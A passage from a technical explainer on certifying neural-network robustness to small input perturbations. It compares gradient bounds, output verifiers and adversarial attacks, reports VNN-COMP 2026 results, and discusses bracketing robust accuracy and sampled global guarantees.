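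- Linear bounds, as in Fast-Lin, replace the ReLU with a line below it, here $x/2$. Then $g \ge 2 - x + x/2 = 2 - x/2$, which is at least $2 - r/2$. This certifies a radius of 4.
- A mixed-integer program keeps the choice between on and off as a variable, as LipMIP does. Its minimum is 2 for every $r$, so it certifies the whole ball however large. Branch and bound gets the same answer by treating negative and positive inputs separately.

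The gradient bound certifies half as much as the linear bounds, even though its $L$ is exact, because the norm measures only the size of the slope and not whether it goes up or down.

Interval bounds can also do worse than a gradient bound. For $2 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $2 - |x|$, the gradient bound gives the exact radius of 2 at $x = 0$. Interval bounds certify a radius of only 1 because they allow both ReLUs to be active at once.

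The gradient bound certifies less than a verifier does, but it also limits how fast the output can change, which is useful where there is no decision to certify. If a network predicts a temperature and $L = 3$, an error of 0.1 in the input shifts the prediction by at most 0.3. $L$ can also be used to compare two networks over the same region, and a training method can penalize it. Every other input in the ball also has a certified radius, equal to its margin divided by $L$, as long as that radius stays inside the ball. A verifier's answer usually applies to only one decision and one distance.

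The table sets the three kinds of evidence side by side. "Gradient bound" here means a sound one.

| | Attack | Gradient bound | Output verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run | harmful input, upper bound on the minimal perturbation | certified radius, a lower bound | proof for one distance, or a harmful input |
| Inconclusive run | the search failed | $L$ is loose, or the slope is harmless | bounds too loose, or out of time |
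| More skill or computing time | lowers the upper bound | raises the lower bound | settles more inputs |
| Masked gradients | network looks too robust | certified radius shrinks | need not matter |

Goodfellow's staircase with narrow ramps is an example of the last row. A gradient attack that starts on a flat part gets a gradient of zero and doesn't move. A sound gradient bound has to include the ramps, so with the earlier numbers, $L$ is 400 million on any ball that contains one, and the certified radius is five billionths. Interval arithmetic on the outputs gives a certified radius of about 0.498, which is correct. It works because the staircase never decreases, so its values at the two ends of an interval bound all those in between.

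Attacks need less computation than gradient bounds and work on larger networks. Each step of AutoAttack's gradient attack needs one forward and one backward pass, and a run takes 100 steps, so the attack can be used on any network that fits on a graphics card. Exact output verification, by contrast, can take exponential time. Even with their slow method, Croce and colleagues attacked a network with 2.9 million units, about thirty times as many as in the largest network with a guaranteed local gradient bound.

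### The 2026 verification competition

Output verifiers have an annual competition, in which every tool gets the same networks, properties and time limits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams. In 2026 there were eleven teams with thirteen tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A typical task is one image, one network and one distance. The tool has to prove that the decision holds or produce an input that breaks it. (Some tasks concern other properties, such as the safety of a controller.)

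The table shows main-track results for five of the tools. The last column counts wrong answers, including claims of a violation without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds on a graphics card, splits undecided cases by branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools all combine linear bounds with branch and bound, as they did the previous year. Shi and colleagues used the same combination for gradients.

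The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply the input, and the organizers run the network on it. A false proof is therefore caught only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the last column may miss errors. A tool loses 150 points for an error and earns 10 for a correct answer. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to submit proofs that others can check.

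Rounding complicates the checking of counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample whose input violated the limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference run of the network also rounds.

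Verifiers fail to settle some images even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One set of tasks used six such convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Its designers first ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, then included three images per network that it had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

### Bracketing the true value

For the same inputs, the true robust accuracy lies between the accuracy proven by a certificate and the accuracy measured under attack. The tightest example on RobustBench is a small five-layer CIFAR-10 network whose developers trained it for verification. They proved robustness for 32.24% of test images, and the network classified 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, which leaves only about 40 of the 10,000 images undecided. But its ordinary accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of the network at the top of the list, for which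 RobustBench gives no proven figure. Han and Kim's grafted network lies between these extremes, with bounds of 52% and 56% for perturbations a quarter as large.

When the upper and lower bounds on robustness are far apart, either may be loose. Croce and colleagues tested an MNIST network that others had trained to be provably robust. At a Euclidean distance of 2, the Carlini-Wagner attack gave a robust accuracy of 66.2%, while the search over linear pieces gave 14.8%. Anyone who compared a certificate with the first figure would have attributed the gap to the certificate, even though more than 50 percentage points of it came from the attack.

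A complete verifier can bound the minimal perturbation of a single image from above and below without an attack. Bosman, Berger and colleagues did this by binary search in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. If the verifier proves the decision safe at 0.02 and finds a counterexample at 0.04, the next query is 0.03. Because some queries take far longer than others, they tested several distances in parallel and stopped any query that another result had made unnecessary. For example, a proof at 0.03 also proves the decision safe at every smaller distance.

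Bosman and colleagues applied the search to 12 MNIST networks. For 11 of them, the resulting distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve), so a few images tolerate much larger changes than most. An image whose classification was hard to change on one network also tended to be hard to change on the others. For some CIFAR-10 and traffic sign networks, verification took so much computation that time-outs left the brackets wide. They add that no current verifier scales to the largest networks, which have billions of parameters.

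### Combining formal and attack-based checks

The competition's tools already search for proofs and counterexamples together. One of them, ACT, also checks its own proofs by running the network on sample inputs and testing whether the resulting values lie within the bounds it has calculated. Any value outside those bounds means the verifier has an error.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, use local checks to reach a conclusion about inputs that nobody has tested. They draw random inputs from the data and record two numbers for each, the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest harmful input. A verifier or an attack can supply the distance. The sample needs at least

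$$s \ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon \ln 2}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 2\ln(2s) - \ln\big(1 - e^{-s\epsilon/8}\big)\Big)$$

inputs, where $\epsilon$ is the share of exceptions one is willing to accept and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. With both at 1%, about 6,800 inputs are enough. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, because the argument uses only the two recorded numbers.

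Suppose that among the sampled inputs with at least 90% confidence, the least robust has its nearest harmful input at distance 0.02. Then, with 99% certainty, fewer than 1% of all inputs from the same source both reach that confidence and have a harmful input closer than 0.02. If 80% of inputs reach that confidence, fewer than 1.25% of those have a harmful input closer than 0.02.

Unlike CLEVER, this method samples the original inputs rather than the changes to them, which fits ordinary use because ordinary inputs arrive more or less at random. The guarantee is only as good as the local check. If the distances come from an attack, they are upper bounds, so the guarantee is only that this attack would rarely find anything closer. A verifier can prove the distances, but only for networks small enough to verify. An adversary who can also choose the original input may look for the rare inputs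 that are exceptions to the guarantee.

### Changes and inputs that none of the methods covers

All these results depend on a norm, and many changes that look harmless are large in every common norm. Moving a picture with a sharp black and white edge sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1, the largest change possible. Robustness under one norm may not carry over to another, as the MNIST network with 3.2% showed. RobustBench keeps a separate leaderboard for common corruptions such as noise and blur, where the best networks reach 92.78% accuracy on a fixed set of corrupted images, which is not a worst-case measure. None of the top three entries appears on the leaderboard for small pixel changes. DeepJ's certificates for haze and rotation cover a few changes of this kind.

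Local robustness also says nothing about whether the decision is right. A certificate around a misclassified image proves that the error is stable.

A certified radius applies to only one input. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distances for training images and those for test images, which suggests that such results carry over to new images of the same kind. Blohm and colleagues provide a guarantee of this, but only for inputs from the same source. If a traffic sign classifier's developers tested it only on daytime photographs, neither result applies to the pictures it receives at night.
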